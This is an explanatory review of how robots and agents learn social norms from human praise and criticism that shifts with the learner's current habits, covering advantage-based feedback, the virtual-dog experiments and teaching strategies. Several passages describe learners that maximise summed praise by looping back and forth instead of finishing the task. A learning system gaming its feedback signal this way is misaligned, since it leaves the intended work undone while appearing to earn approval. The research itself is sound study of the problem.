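# Learning human norms from evaluative feedback that depends on the learner's current policy

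## Teaching by praise and criticism: the basic concepts

Evaluative feedback is a signal from a teacher that rates an action the learner has just taken, such as praise, a scolding, a treat or a score from one to ten. Animal trainers rely heavily on such signals. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) cite animals that guide the blind and animals that locate mines in the ocean as proof that people can teach complex behaviour with very simple positive and negative signals. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to teach robots and software agents in the same way. Part of the attraction is that the teacher need not be able to do the task herself. She only has to judge the learner's behaviour accurately, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*.

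A teacher may judge an action against the learner's usual behaviour. For example, she may praise loud talk at dinner from a child who normally shouts but frown at it from a child who is normally quiet. This kind of feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that it changes with the learner's habits even when the action, the situation and the teacher's aim stay the same. Drift is the wider term for any change over time in the feedback that one action receives, including changes that occur because the teacher gets tired or changes her mind. MacGlashan and colleagues found policy-dependent feedback in people who trained a virtual dog. Such feedback causes problems for the many learning methods built on the assumption that the same action in the same situation should get the same score every time.

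### A learner, a teacher and a norm

Imagine a robot that carries supplies around a hospital. On its way to the pharmacy it comes to a ward where patients are asleep. It can speed through, drive through slowly, or take another corridor. A nurse watches and scores what it does.

A norm is a standard that people hold about what one must, may or must not do in a given context. The nurse's norm is that robots go round a quiet ward whenever there is a way round. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly narrower definition: a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, which people back with sanctions that others can see. In its opening example, a care robot, like a new member of staff, has to work out a care home's unwritten expectations from the way people react. The hospital robot likewise has to rely on the nurse's reactions. Nothing physical stops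 it from speeding past the beds, so it cannot discover the norm by finding out which routes are open.

### Policy, reward, value and advantage

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves by trial and error. A *situation* s (usually called a "state") is everything that currently matters for the choice, such as where the robot is and whether the patients are asleep. An *action* a is one of the things the learner can do in a given situation. The learner's *policy* π is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses action a in situation s. A robot that speeds through quiet wards nine times in ten has π(speed | quiet ward) = 0.9.

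A *reward function* R(s, a) is a fixed rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. The learner should maximise the sum of these numbers over time, so accepting a low reward now can be worthwhile if it leads to higher ones later. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step ahead and 8.1 two steps ahead.

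The *value* V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect from situation s onwards if it follows policy π:

V^π(s) = E_π[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

Here E_π stands for the average over everything that might happen under π. The *action-value* Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for a learner that first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy. If s′ is the situation that comes next,

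Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[ V^π(s′) ]

Suppose that driving slowly earns the robot 1.5 at once and leaves it in a situation with value 5. With γ = 0.9, its action-value is 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. The two quantities fit together simply, because V is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the learner chooses each action:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s, a)

That leaves the *advantage*, on which most of what follows depends:

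A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour in that situation. Even a decent action has a negative advantage if the learner normally does something better.

In the ward example, whose numbers are invented for illustration, speeding through has a long-run value (Q) of 0, driving slowly has 6, and going round has 10. These values stay fixed because the robot meets the ward once on each trip and only its policy at the ward changes. At first it speeds through 90% of the time and tries each of the other two routes 5% of the time. Its value at the ward is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.8, and the advantage of driving slowly is 6 − 0.8 = 5.2. Later its policy shifts to driving slowly, and later still to going round.

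| Usual behaviour | Probabilities (speed, slow, round) | V | Advantage of speeding | Advantage of driving slowly | Advantage of going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds through | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.8 | −0.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 |
| Drives slowly | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 5.9 | −5.9 | +0.1 | +4.1 |
| Goes round | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 9.3 | −9.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 |

A nurse whose scores followed the advantage would praise slow driving warmly at first, hardly react to it once it was routine, and criticise it after the robot had learned to go round. The score for slow driving turns negative when the robot's value at the ward rises above 6. The nurse would never criticise going round, but the praise for it would fall from +9.2 to +0.7, and would reach zero if the robot always went round. MacGlashan and colleagues derive both patterns for any situation with a bad, a middling and a best action, provided the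 learner already behaves optimally everywhere else.

The differences between the scores are the same in every row of the table. Going round scores 4 more than driving slowly, and driving slowly scores 6 more than speeding, because each row subtracts a single number from all three action-values. But the robot does not see a whole row. It takes one action and receives one score, and its policy may have changed by the time it has tried the other two.

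The nurse cannot read the values 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 directly from the robot, so she has to estimate its policy from what she has seen it do, as MacGlashan and colleagues note. Her *baseline*, the level of behaviour against which she judges an action, is therefore the robot's usual behaviour as she perceives it, which may lag behind its current policy.

### The usual assumption

Most work on learning from people starts from a simpler picture. There is one reward function, the person knows it at least implicitly, and each piece of feedback is a noisy reading of it. For scores on single actions this amounts to

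score = R(s, a) + noise

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the assumption a general form that also covers demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off. They treat any feedback as a choice c from a set of options, and assume that people choose better options more often:

P(c | r) ∝ exp( β · r(c) )

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for, and β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the best option nearly every time. The learner then runs the inference backwards with Bayes' rule, and raises its belief in those reward functions that would have made the person's choice likely. To combine many pieces of feedback it multiplies their probabilities, on the further assumption that the pieces are independent of one another once the reward function is given.

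Treating disagreement between scores as noise is sensible when the teacher is careless. If she scores the same action 5 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday, the learner can average the two, and more data will bring the average closer to the truth. But the scores of +5.2 and −3.3 for driving slowly are both exact. The difference between them is information about the robot's own habits, and a learner that treats the difference as noise will lose that information by averaging.

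Jeon and colleagues see the problem in the case of reward and punishment. They warn against taking praise literally as a number to maximise, because studies show that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. Their remedy is to read praise as a comparison, in which the robot's path beat the path that the person expected:

P(praise) = exp( β · r(actual) ) / [ exp( β · r(actual) ) + exp( β · r(expected) ) ]

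Suppose β = 1 and the ward's long-run values are used in place of the rewards of whole paths. A nurse who expects the robot to speed through will praise slow driving with probability 99.8%. If she expects it to go round, the probability is 1.8%. One fixed reward function produces both figures, so a learner can still treat feedback as evidence about a fixed reward function, but only if it knows or can guess what the teacher expected at the time.

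### Four things a score could mean

A learner can interpret a score in at least four ways, and should use it differently under each. The test case is driving slowly through the ward.

The score could be an immediate reward. The nurse then rates only the current step and gives slow driving 1.5. The robot must account for later consequences itself, by adding up scores over time and finding the policy with the largest sum. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in which a human trainer's feedback entered an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm as rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. The learner did well while the feedback was consistent and worse as it became less consistent.

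A score could instead stand for long-run value. The nurse has already taken the consequences into account, slow driving gets 6, and the robot should simply choose whichever action scores highest, with no summing at all. This reading leaves open whose future behaviour she has in mind. If she imagines that the robot will behave from now on as she wants it to, her scores do not depend on its policy. If she forecasts what this particular robot will really do next, they do. (The ward hides the difference, because the robot's behaviour elsewhere never changes.)

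Alternatively, the score could label the action right or wrong, depending on whether it was the best one available. Driving slowly would then be wrong because the robot could have gone round, whether it usually speeds or usually goes round. A learner that interprets scores this way counts the labels for each action and allows for the teacher's occasional mistakes.

The last possibility is that the score measures improvement over current behaviour, which is called the advantage. Slow driving gets +5.2, +0.1 or −3.3 depending on the robot's habits. The score shows in which direction to change the current policy, and it goes out of date once the policy changes. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of reward signals that change during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) argues that policy-dependent feedback is mathematically distinct from a reward and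 is better described as an advantage.

The moving baseline makes this last kind of score unstable; the subtraction itself is harmless. A strict nurse who always compared the robot with ideal behaviour would give speeding −10, driving slowly −4 and going round 0, on the first day and on the last. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) uses similar simulated teachers, which score actions by their advantage under the teacher's own optimal policy, and rightly classes their feedback as policy-independent.

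A learner cannot tell from a single number on a slider which reading is correct, so the choice rests on what teachers actually do. Specialists do not always agree even on which reading a given algorithm assumes. TAMER, a method from 2009, learns to predict the teacher's scores and picks the action with the highest prediction. Zhang and colleagues described it in a 2019 survey as treating feedback as a reward function, but a 2021 survey with the same lead authors lists it among the methods that treat feedback as value. Advise, a 2013 method that uses right-or-wrong labels, is classified under policy labels in the first survey and under reward in the second.

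### Why this matters for norms

A norm is meant to stay the same while the learner improves. The rule about quiet wards is the same now as it was on the first day, when the robot sped past every bed. That makes a reward function a natural way to represent norms, and *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) treats a set of context-specific norms as a reward function for the robot to estimate.

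The approach works if the feedback is as consistent as the norm. NormGym, a simulated community that Li and colleagues built to test how well AI agents learn unfamiliar rules, meets this condition. The hidden norm does not change within an episode, and an agent that breaks it gets a red X for one time step. Whether the X appears depends on the norm and on what has just happened, not on the agent's past behaviour, so a habitual offender gets no credit for a milder offence. Even with such consistent feedback, the strongest language model they tested completed its task without a violation in only 55.3% of test episodes.

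The robot can misread the scores of a nurse who judges by improvement in two ways. Early on, it receives +5.2 for driving slowly through the ward, which breaches the norm, though less seriously than speeding. If the robot takes praise for permission, it concludes that slow driving is allowed. Weeks later it receives −3.3 for the same thing and may conclude that the hospital has changed its rules. Averaging does not help, because the mean depends on when the robot collected its scores, even though the norm stays the same. Ten scores for slow driving from each of the three stages give a mean of about +0.7, while two from each of the first two stages and twenty from the last give about −2.3.

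Hsiung and colleagues ran an early test of norm teaching with both kinds of score, though only with simulated teachers. Their learner had to reach a goal in a small grid world without entering prohibited rooms, and it stored what it learned as a reward function. When the teacher's scores depended on the learner's current policy, a far-sighted learner reached the goal but often broke the rules, while a short-sighted one kept the rules but hardly ever reached the goal. When the scores did not depend on the current policy, far-sighted learners reached the goal with few violations. The worse results could come from policy-dependence or from the teacher's time horizon, because the policy-dependent teachers all took a long view of consequences and the policy-independent ones all took a short view. Hsiung and colleagues themselves point to a mismatch between the teacher's time horizon and the learner's.

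## What human teachers respond to: the evidence for policy-dependent feedback

The nurse who scores by improvement is hypothetical, and the teachers in Hsiung and colleagues' test were computer programs. The main evidence that real people score this way is a single online experiment that MacGlashan and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay.

### The virtual-dog experiment

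Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible while keeping off the green ones. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), written by one of the experimenters, describes a grid with two rows and five columns. The yellow square was in the bottom right corner, the dog started one square in from the bottom left, and two green squares of grass lay between them.

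A "bad" dog walked straight across the grass and reached the goal in three steps. A "good" dog avoided the grass by going up at once, along the top row and down to the goal, which took five steps. An "alright" dog also avoided the grass, but it first stepped left, away from the goal, and needed seven steps.

The researchers randomly split people into three groups and told them that, after earlier training, their dog's behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. Each person then watched three episodes and scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The slider's labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "Do Nothing" at zero, to praise and treats. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, regardless of its earlier scores. The researchers compared the groups' scores for the first step of the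 third episode, when every dog made the same move to the left.

| Group | Dog in episodes 1 and 2 | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero (Wilcoxon signed-rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, one-sided p < 0.05 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, two-sided p < 0.01 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, one-sided p < 0.05 |

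The scores differed across the three groups (Kruskal–Wallis test, p < 0.01). The improving group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly from each other.

If people gave each action a fixed score, the three means would be equal apart from chance. The action, situation and instructions were the same for everyone, so the difference must come from what people had seen of the dog or heard about it beforehand. This is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy as the teacher perceives it.

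The evidence that criticism turns into praise is weaker than the evidence that the scores differ. A Z of 1.71 gives a one-sided p of about 0.044, while a two-sided test would give about 0.087. The one-sided test is defensible because MacGlashan and colleagues had predicted the direction. People in the improving group also disagreed a good deal. At least half of them gave scores of 24 or more, yet the mean was 9.8, so the rest must have averaged below zero.

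Neither the published paper nor Wang's thesis gives the number of participants. Working backwards from the means, standard deviations and test statistics suggests roughly 20 to 30 people per group. That estimate treats the scores as bell-shaped, which is doubtful for the improving group.

### How well the advantage fits

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage as a good model of human feedback, which is a stronger claim than that feedback depends on the learner's policy. The dog experiment only partly supports the stronger claim.

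If the dog loses 1 point for each step and 5 for each square of grass (invented numbers), the route across the grass scores −13, the "alright" route −7 and the "good" route −5. A teacher who compared the "alright" route with the dog's earlier route would give +6 in the improving group, 0 in the steady group and −2 in the degrading group. The signs stay the same for any penalty above 2 points per square of grass.

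The improving and degrading groups' mean scores have the same sign as the advantage, but the steady group's does not. A step that the dog always takes has an advantage of zero, yet the steady group gave it a mean score of −18.3, the lowest of the three. The degrading group should have given the lowest scores, but its mean was 7.5 points higher than the steady group's. With 25 people in each group, that gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the order of these two groups is uncertain. The steady group's distance from zero is much less likely to be due to chance. In an earlier preprint, MacGlashan and colleagues had predicted only that the improving group would give higher scores than the others, and it did.

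The advantage also assumes that the dog returns to its usual policy after the step. A bad dog that stepped left might then turn round and walk across the grass. That would lose it 15 points instead of 13 on the numbers above, so the step's advantage would be −2. People who praised the step presumably took it as the start of a better route, but it is unclear how easily they could have recognised that route. According to the published paper, participants watched examples of each kind of behaviour before training, whereas Wang writes that they watched only the kind their own dog had learned.

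For the teaching of norms, the experiment's most important limit is that the "alright" dog broke no rule; it kept off the grass and only wasted time. The improving group therefore praised a dog that had stopped breaking a prohibition. The nurse, by contrast, praises slow driving, which still breaks a rule but less badly. Real teachers may also praise a lesser breach, but they may be stricter about prohibitions than about wasted time, and this experiment cannot tell us which.

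A proper test of the advantage would look at the size of the scores as well as their sign. The dogs in the experiment had completely fixed habits, whereas the advantage changes gradually with the learner's probabilities. Take a robot that drives slowly through the ward with probability p and otherwise speeds. With the values used earlier, V = 6p, so the advantage of driving slowly is

A = 6 − 6p = 6(1 − p)

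The score should be 4.5 for a robot that drives slowly on a quarter of its trips, 3 at half, 1.5 at three quarters, and 0 if it always does. An experimenter could show teachers robots that differ in this fraction and check whether the scores fall along a straight line. Wang uses the advantage to simulate human feedback but acknowledges that real feedback is richer and sometimes unpredictable, and that better models of it are possible.

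### Why punish a dog that has not changed?

One explanation, from Wang, is that a trainer who sees no progress for a long time may become disappointed and give nothing, or even a punishment, for behaviour she used to reward. He compares this with how people treat real dogs, giving a puppy a huge treat for learning to sit but sometimes giving a well-trained adult dog nothing for sitting.

The puppy fits the plain advantage, since the treats merely shrink to zero. Disappointment requires something more, namely a teacher who expects the learner to improve:

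score = Q(s, a) − [ V^π(s) + expected progress ]

With 1 point of expected progress, the invented scores for the three groups become +5, −1 and −3. The steady dog now gets a negative score, though a milder one than the degrading dog's.

People may instead have been reacting to whether the dog seemed to listen. In the steady group, someone who had already scolded the dog twice for stepping left saw it do so a third time, apparently ignoring her. In the degrading group, the step left was the dog's first lapse. In the improving group, the dog had probably been scolded for walking on the grass and now kept off it, so it seemed to have obeyed. This account fits the order of all three means, but the experiment cannot separate it from a preference for improvement, because the dog that improved was also the dog that seemed to obey.

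Part of each score may also have been independent of the dog's policy. The instructions asked for the fastest clean route, so the step to the left is a mistake for any dog. A constant penalty of 15, plus a bonus of 25 for a dog that avoids the grass for the first time, comes within five points of every group's mean. A teacher who scored this way would give feedback that depends on the policy but doesn't follow the advantage.

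The labels are a further complication, because a person told that her dog was "bad" may have expected little of it regardless of what she had seen it do. After watching the dog walk across the grass twice, she might also have found almost any other step good by contrast. That would be a general feature of human judgement rather than a teaching strategy.

These explanations all make feedback depend on the learner's past, but they would lead to different scores later in training. If the dog never changed, a disappointed teacher would become steadily harsher, while one whose scores followed the advantage would keep giving zero. A contrast effect should fade with the memory of the grass. Three episodes are too few to tell these explanations apart.

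### Feedback that fades during training

The evidence before the dog experiment was weaker. Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on, and MacGlashan and colleagues cite three studies that observed this. Isbell and colleagues (2001) had an agent learn from the users of an online chat room, Knox and colleagues (2012) studied how humans teach agents, and Ho and colleagues (2015) ran the experiments on reward cycles discussed in the next section. *Learning Something from Nothing*, a paper on three user studies in which people trained virtual agents, also cites earlier work in which users gave more neutral feedback over time.

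The decline could come from a moving baseline, like the nurse's shrinking praise for going round, or from fatigue, since a tired nurse would also score less often towards the end of her shift. In ordinary training the learner improves while the teacher tires, so a falling amount of feedback fits both explanations equally well. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge this, so they looked at whether people praised or criticised the same action.

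An experiment could separate the two explanations by making the learner worse again late in the session. A tired teacher would stay quiet, and a teacher who judged by the learner's usual behaviour would start criticising.

The dog experiment controls for fatigue reasonably well, since everyone scored the crucial step at the start of the third episode. The control is imperfect because the routes differed in length, so by then participants had scored 14 steps in the steady group, 10 in the degrading group and 6 in the improving group. However, the slider started at its midpoint each time, so a participant who had stopped making an effort would have left it near zero. Fatigue alone is therefore a poor explanation for a mean of −18.3, though impatience might have played a part.

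The cause of the decline matters because the learner has to decide how to interpret silence. *Learning Something from Nothing* describes the problem for a learner that gets a 0 on a scale where −1 and +1 are also possible. The 0 could be a reason to carry on, since it beats −1, or to try something else, since another action might have earned +1. The learner should carry on if the teacher is silent because good behaviour has become routine, but should conclude nothing from the silence if she is just tired.

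### Scores that follow the action alone

People do not always use a moving baseline so visibly. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game in which the player looks for three cards that fit together under rules about number, shape, colour and fill. Each board had one correct answer, and the robot made several scripted mistakes before finding it.

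The researchers then fitted a simple formula to each person's scores, based on how many of the robot's three cards belonged to the correct answer and how many of the four rules the cards satisfied. The formula did not include the robot's earlier attempts, yet it accounted for an average of 84% of the variation in a person's scores, with a range from 61% to 98%. Nine people gave weight only to the correct cards, seven only to the rules, and twenty to both. People did not score the robot more generously on boards that they had found difficult themselves (the correlation was 0.01).

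This looks like feedback with a fixed standard, and it shows at least that a model without history can fit human scores closely. But it is a weak test of policy-dependence. The experimenters had told participants that the robot would not change its behaviour during the session, so participants had little reason to encourage progress. On most boards the robot's attempts also improved on at least one of the two measures, so if participants gave a bonus for improvement, the formula would attribute it to the cards or the rules. In addition, 8 of each person's 34 scores were for correct answers. Those scores averaged 9.87, which any formula that rewards closeness to the answer will predict easily.

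The scales may also have affected how people scored. A scale from "very poor" to "excellent" resembles a school mark, with an obvious top score for a robot that finds the right cards. A slider that runs from an electric shock to a treat encourages participants to think about what the dog needs next. Researchers could fairly easily test whether the wording of a scale can shift people from one way of scoring to the other by giving both scales to people who watch the same learner.

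### Teaching norms: instruct or evaluate

Someone who teaches a norm can also tell the learner what to do. For example, the nurse could say "go round" before the robot reaches the ward, instead of waiting to score what it does there.

In the experiment described in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare seting, and could either instruct it or evaluate an action it proposed. Participants adapted their choice of method, and 89.5% used both. In the human data from *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, teachers also mixed the two methods, and their choice depended on how expert the robot seemed and how much progress it was making. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) reports that teachers responded to the robot's recent performance,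 its overall progress and their own growing trust in it.

People who teach norms evidently track how competent the learner is, which they would have to do to judge actions against the learner's usual behaviour. But these findings are about which teaching method people choose. A teacher could switch between instructing and evaluating as the robot improved, and still give a particular action the same score every time she evaluated it.

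A teacher's choice between instructing and scoring also affects which scores the robot receives. Suppose the nurse gives instructions while she distrusts the robot and starts scoring it only once it seems competent. If her scores don't depend on the robot's policy, it only lacks scores for its early behavior. If they do, nearly all of them will come from the period when the baseline was high, and driving slowly will look worse than it would with scores from all of training. A switch to instruction would also make scores rarer, as habit and fatigue do.

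The design of the dog experiment would carry over easily to norms. One group of teachers could watch a robot speed past the beds in the ward, while another watched a robot go round instead. Both groups would then score the same proposed action, a slow drive past the beds. If the first group praised the slow drive and the second criticized it, that would be direct evidence that people reward a lesser breach when it improves on the robot's earlier behavior.

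### Can teachers tell what the policy is?

MacGlashan and colleagues left open how people form their impression of a learner's usual behaviour. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell if a learner has got better or worse, which is a closely related ability.

The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed data from 280. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls in a grid world with patches of lava, and marked the actions they would have chosen differently. The system then proposed a new policy, choosing the ready-made one that agreed best with these corrections. Most participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. There were five rounds of this, and the researchers had warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

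The warning did not help much. Some participants compared the two policies on the board they had just corrected. When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, they picked the better policy only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Others compared the policies on a board chosen to maximize the difference in score, and they were right 72.7% of the time. Solomon and colleagues attribute the errors to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps.

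Some of these errors are understandable, since a policy that is worse overall can still do better on the one board a person has seen. When the update had improved the agent, the same-board viewers judged that board well, choosing correctly 89.8% of the time, against 77.7% for those who saw the board with the largest contrast. They also rated the demonstrations as more helpful for seeing the effect of their feedback (5.06 against 4.55), even though they were worse at spotting harmful updates.

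The nurse has less information than these participants. She sees one trip at a time and has to compare it with trips she remembers, perhaps from a different corridor. If she believes her teaching has worked, she may set the baseline too high. Suppose the robot still usually drives slowly, so its value at the ward is 5.9, but she thinks it has learned to go round and estimates the value at 9.3. She will then give slow driving feedback of 6 − 9.3 = −3.3, although its true advantage is 6 − 5.9 = +0.1.

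The same mistake could explain how people scored the steady dog. People who assumed that two episodes of feedback had helped would have expected a better route in the third, and would have scored the same route as a step backwards. This remains a conjecture, because Solomon and colleagues' participants gave corrections instead of scores, and the dog experiment did not ask people what they expected. A robot that receives −3.3 also cannot tell whether it did worse than usual or the nurse overestimates how well it usually does.

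## Why the feedback cannot be summed like a reward

The simplest way to build a learner for a human teacher is to treat her scores as rewards and let a standard algorithm search for the behaviour with the largest total. This can go wrong even if the teacher's scoring never changes, because the learner can collect praise for a step towards the goal, undo the step, and collect the praise again. A moving baseline causes a different problem, because once the teacher has adjusted to the learner's habits, the expected total is zero whatever those habits are.

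### Loops that earn praise

A *positive reward cycle* is a loop of actions that returns the learner to where it started with net positive feedback. Bahrpeyma recalls a well-known case. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a bicycle-riding program extra reward for progress towards a goal, and the program rode in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

Suppose an owner is training a dog to walk along a path and into the house. She gives +1 for each step towards the house, including the last one through the door, and −0.5 for each step back. A dog at the door can go in, which earns 1 and ends the session, or step back and then forward again. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loop is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, and repeating it forever is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 2.1. A dog that maximises its total will therefore never go in. Only a more short-sighted dog,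 with a discount factor below about 0.82, would do so.

The owner could break the loop by praising the intermediate steps less, or by punishing a step back as heavily as she praises a step forward. Feedback above 2.1 for entering the house would also work, but her scale stops at 1.

### Do human teachers avoid the loops?

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used these loops to find out what people think they are doing when they reward and punish. Someone who sees rewards as incentives should avoid such loops, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them, but someone who uses rewards to mark actions as right or wrong has no reason to worry about them.

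The task took place on a grid of three by three tiles. A virtual dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach the house in the top right by moving up twice and then right twice. The four tiles off this route were garden, which the dog had to avoid.

In Experiment 1a, 39 people each scored 24 single steps that covered every possible move on the grid. They used a slider labeled like the one in the virtual-dog experiment, from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Each step came from a different dog, so the scores could not depend on a dog's habits. This separates the problem of loops from that of a moving baseline.

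Of the 39 teachers, 36 produced at least one positive reward cycle. Ho and colleagues based this count on slider positions and, for loops that crossed the garden, on each teacher's judgment of whether a dog would prefer a given mixture of scolding and praise to no feedback. For instance, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and two praises to no feedback.

The longest loop went up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden, and left to the start. Four of these six steps were correct from where the dog stood, including the step out of the garden. A teacher who gave +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one would give the whole loop a total of +2. The participants' scores for the loop added up to +1.20 on average (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61).

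Ho and colleagues prove in an appendix that a positive loop ruins the teaching only when the loop is worth more to the learner than the behaviour the teacher wants. Whether it is worth more depends on the discount factor, the time available and any rewards of the learner's own. The researchers therefore worked out the best policy for a far-sighted learner (discount factor 0.99) under each person's scores. For 38 of the 39 people, that policy went round in a loop.

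### Right steps and permitted tiles

Most teachers followed one of two strategies. A cluster analysis put 15 of them in a group that rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged each step by the tile the dog stepped onto, rewarding any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, and punishing any step into the garden. The remaining eight fell into several small groups. Misunderstanding of the task explains little of the second strategy, because 11 of those 16 teachers had mentioned the house when they described the goal beforehand.

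The tile-markers matter most for norms because their scores sort places into permitted and forbidden ones, much as a norm does. Summing these scores would reward a learner just for being somewhere permitted. For example, a hospital robot that earned a point for every metre of permitted corridor would score highest by driving up and down the corridor all day, which breaks no rule but leaves its deliveries undone.

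Experiment 1b tested whether the wording of the scale caused the loops. Forty people used a scale of physical punishments and rewards, from a shock and a tap to a rub and a biscuit, and another 40 used a scale of only scolding and praise. Loops appeared in the scores of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second. The wording may still affect whether people judge by improvement, but this experiment could not show that because nobody saw the same dog twice.

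### When the dog improves

People might praise intermediate steps generously at first and stop once the dog knows the route. Experiment 2 tested this with one scripted dog that participants believed they were teaching. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained the dog over eight "game days". It acted badly at first, improved, and followed the route perfectly on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-step loop, for which people's scores added up to +0.67 (95% interval 0.31 to 1.06).

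In Experiment 2b, 41 people saw a longer run of good behaviour, with the dog perfect from day 5 to day 11 before it walked the loop on day 12. This time the total was +0.19, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.55, so it may well have been zero. Praise for the correct steps in the loop had fallen to about 0.43 per step, compared with 0.65 at the end of Experiment 2a.

The fading fits a baseline that rises as the dog improves. But if praise follows the advantage, praise for a step that has long been routine should be close to zero, and 0.43 is well above that. Tiredness could again explain the fading, though the totals are some evidence against it. The three correct steps at the start of the loop earned roughly 2 points in Experiment 2a and 1.3 in Experiment 2b, which leaves about −1.3 and −1.1 for the other three steps. Praise therefore weakened more than criticism, whereas a tired teacher would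 probably give less of both. This calculation is rough and compares two different groups of people.

The participants in Experiment 2b also rated the dog's ability each day. Over the first five days, their ratings followed its true ability closely (an average correlation of 0.93) and its daily improvement less closely (0.49). The dog's ability never fell during those five days, so someone who assumed steady progress would also have done well. The ratings may therefore not mean that these participants were better judges than Solomon and colleagues' participants, who often missed harmful updates.

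### When the learner exploits the praise

Experiment 3 used real learning algorithms, so participants could see their praise backfire. Each person trained one of six learners for ten game days of at most ten steps. Four learners maximised the sum of their scores. Two of them learned by trial and error, and two planned ahead using the layout of the grid. The remaining two learners treated each score as evidence about which route the teacher wanted. They started with a list of possible target policies (2,592 for one, 398 for the other) and used Bayes' rule to favour those that made the praised steps correct.

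Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people in each. The learner was a dog that took a random step 20% of the time, a dog that never did so, or a child named Alex who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. The results were similar in all three. People taught every type of learner to stay mostly on the path, but they taught the whole task much more often to learners that treated scores as evidence than to reward-maximisers, which tended to walk back and forth collecting praise.

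Simulated teachers showed that the reward-maximisers could be taught in the time available. They rewarded only the entry into the house, punished steps backwards or into the garden, and succeeded with all six types of learner. The human teachers did not move towards that strategy, and in all three versions they gave no less praise overall to the learners that were exploiting their praise. In the first version they gave slightly more to the learners that planned ahead, by about 0.05 on the scale from −1 to +1. Those learners were the best equipped to maximise reward, but in all three versions they did worse at the task than the ones that learned by trial and error.

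### Feedback as a message about value

An earlier theoretical paper, *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), explains why this might happen by distinguishing two ways of learning from praise. With "reward feedback", praise is good in itself, and the learner tries to get more of it. With "value feedback", praise is information about how much good an action will lead to later.

A value already includes future rewards, so a learner that sums values counts the same rewards several times. If entering the house gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9, then the step that brings the dog to the door has a value of 0.9. Turning back at the door has a value of 0.81, because the dog can be inside two steps later. A dog that sums these values gets 1.71 each time it turns back and returns to the door, compared with 1 for going in. It can therefore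 keep increasing its total without ever entering the house.

Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that the effect of value feedback also lasts after teaching ends. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get praise, she will gradually stop when he is no longer there. If she takes his praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, his silence gives her no reason to change her mind. She may even come to care about sharing for its own sake, which the paper calls "reward update". This is presumably what most people want when they teach a norm.

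Value feedback can also teach a learner about actions other than the one it follows. A toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing on a chair may realise that climbing from there onto the counter and grabbing a knife there are off limits too. He can infer this because the three actions form a plan, and it would make little sense for the first to be bad if the rest were good.

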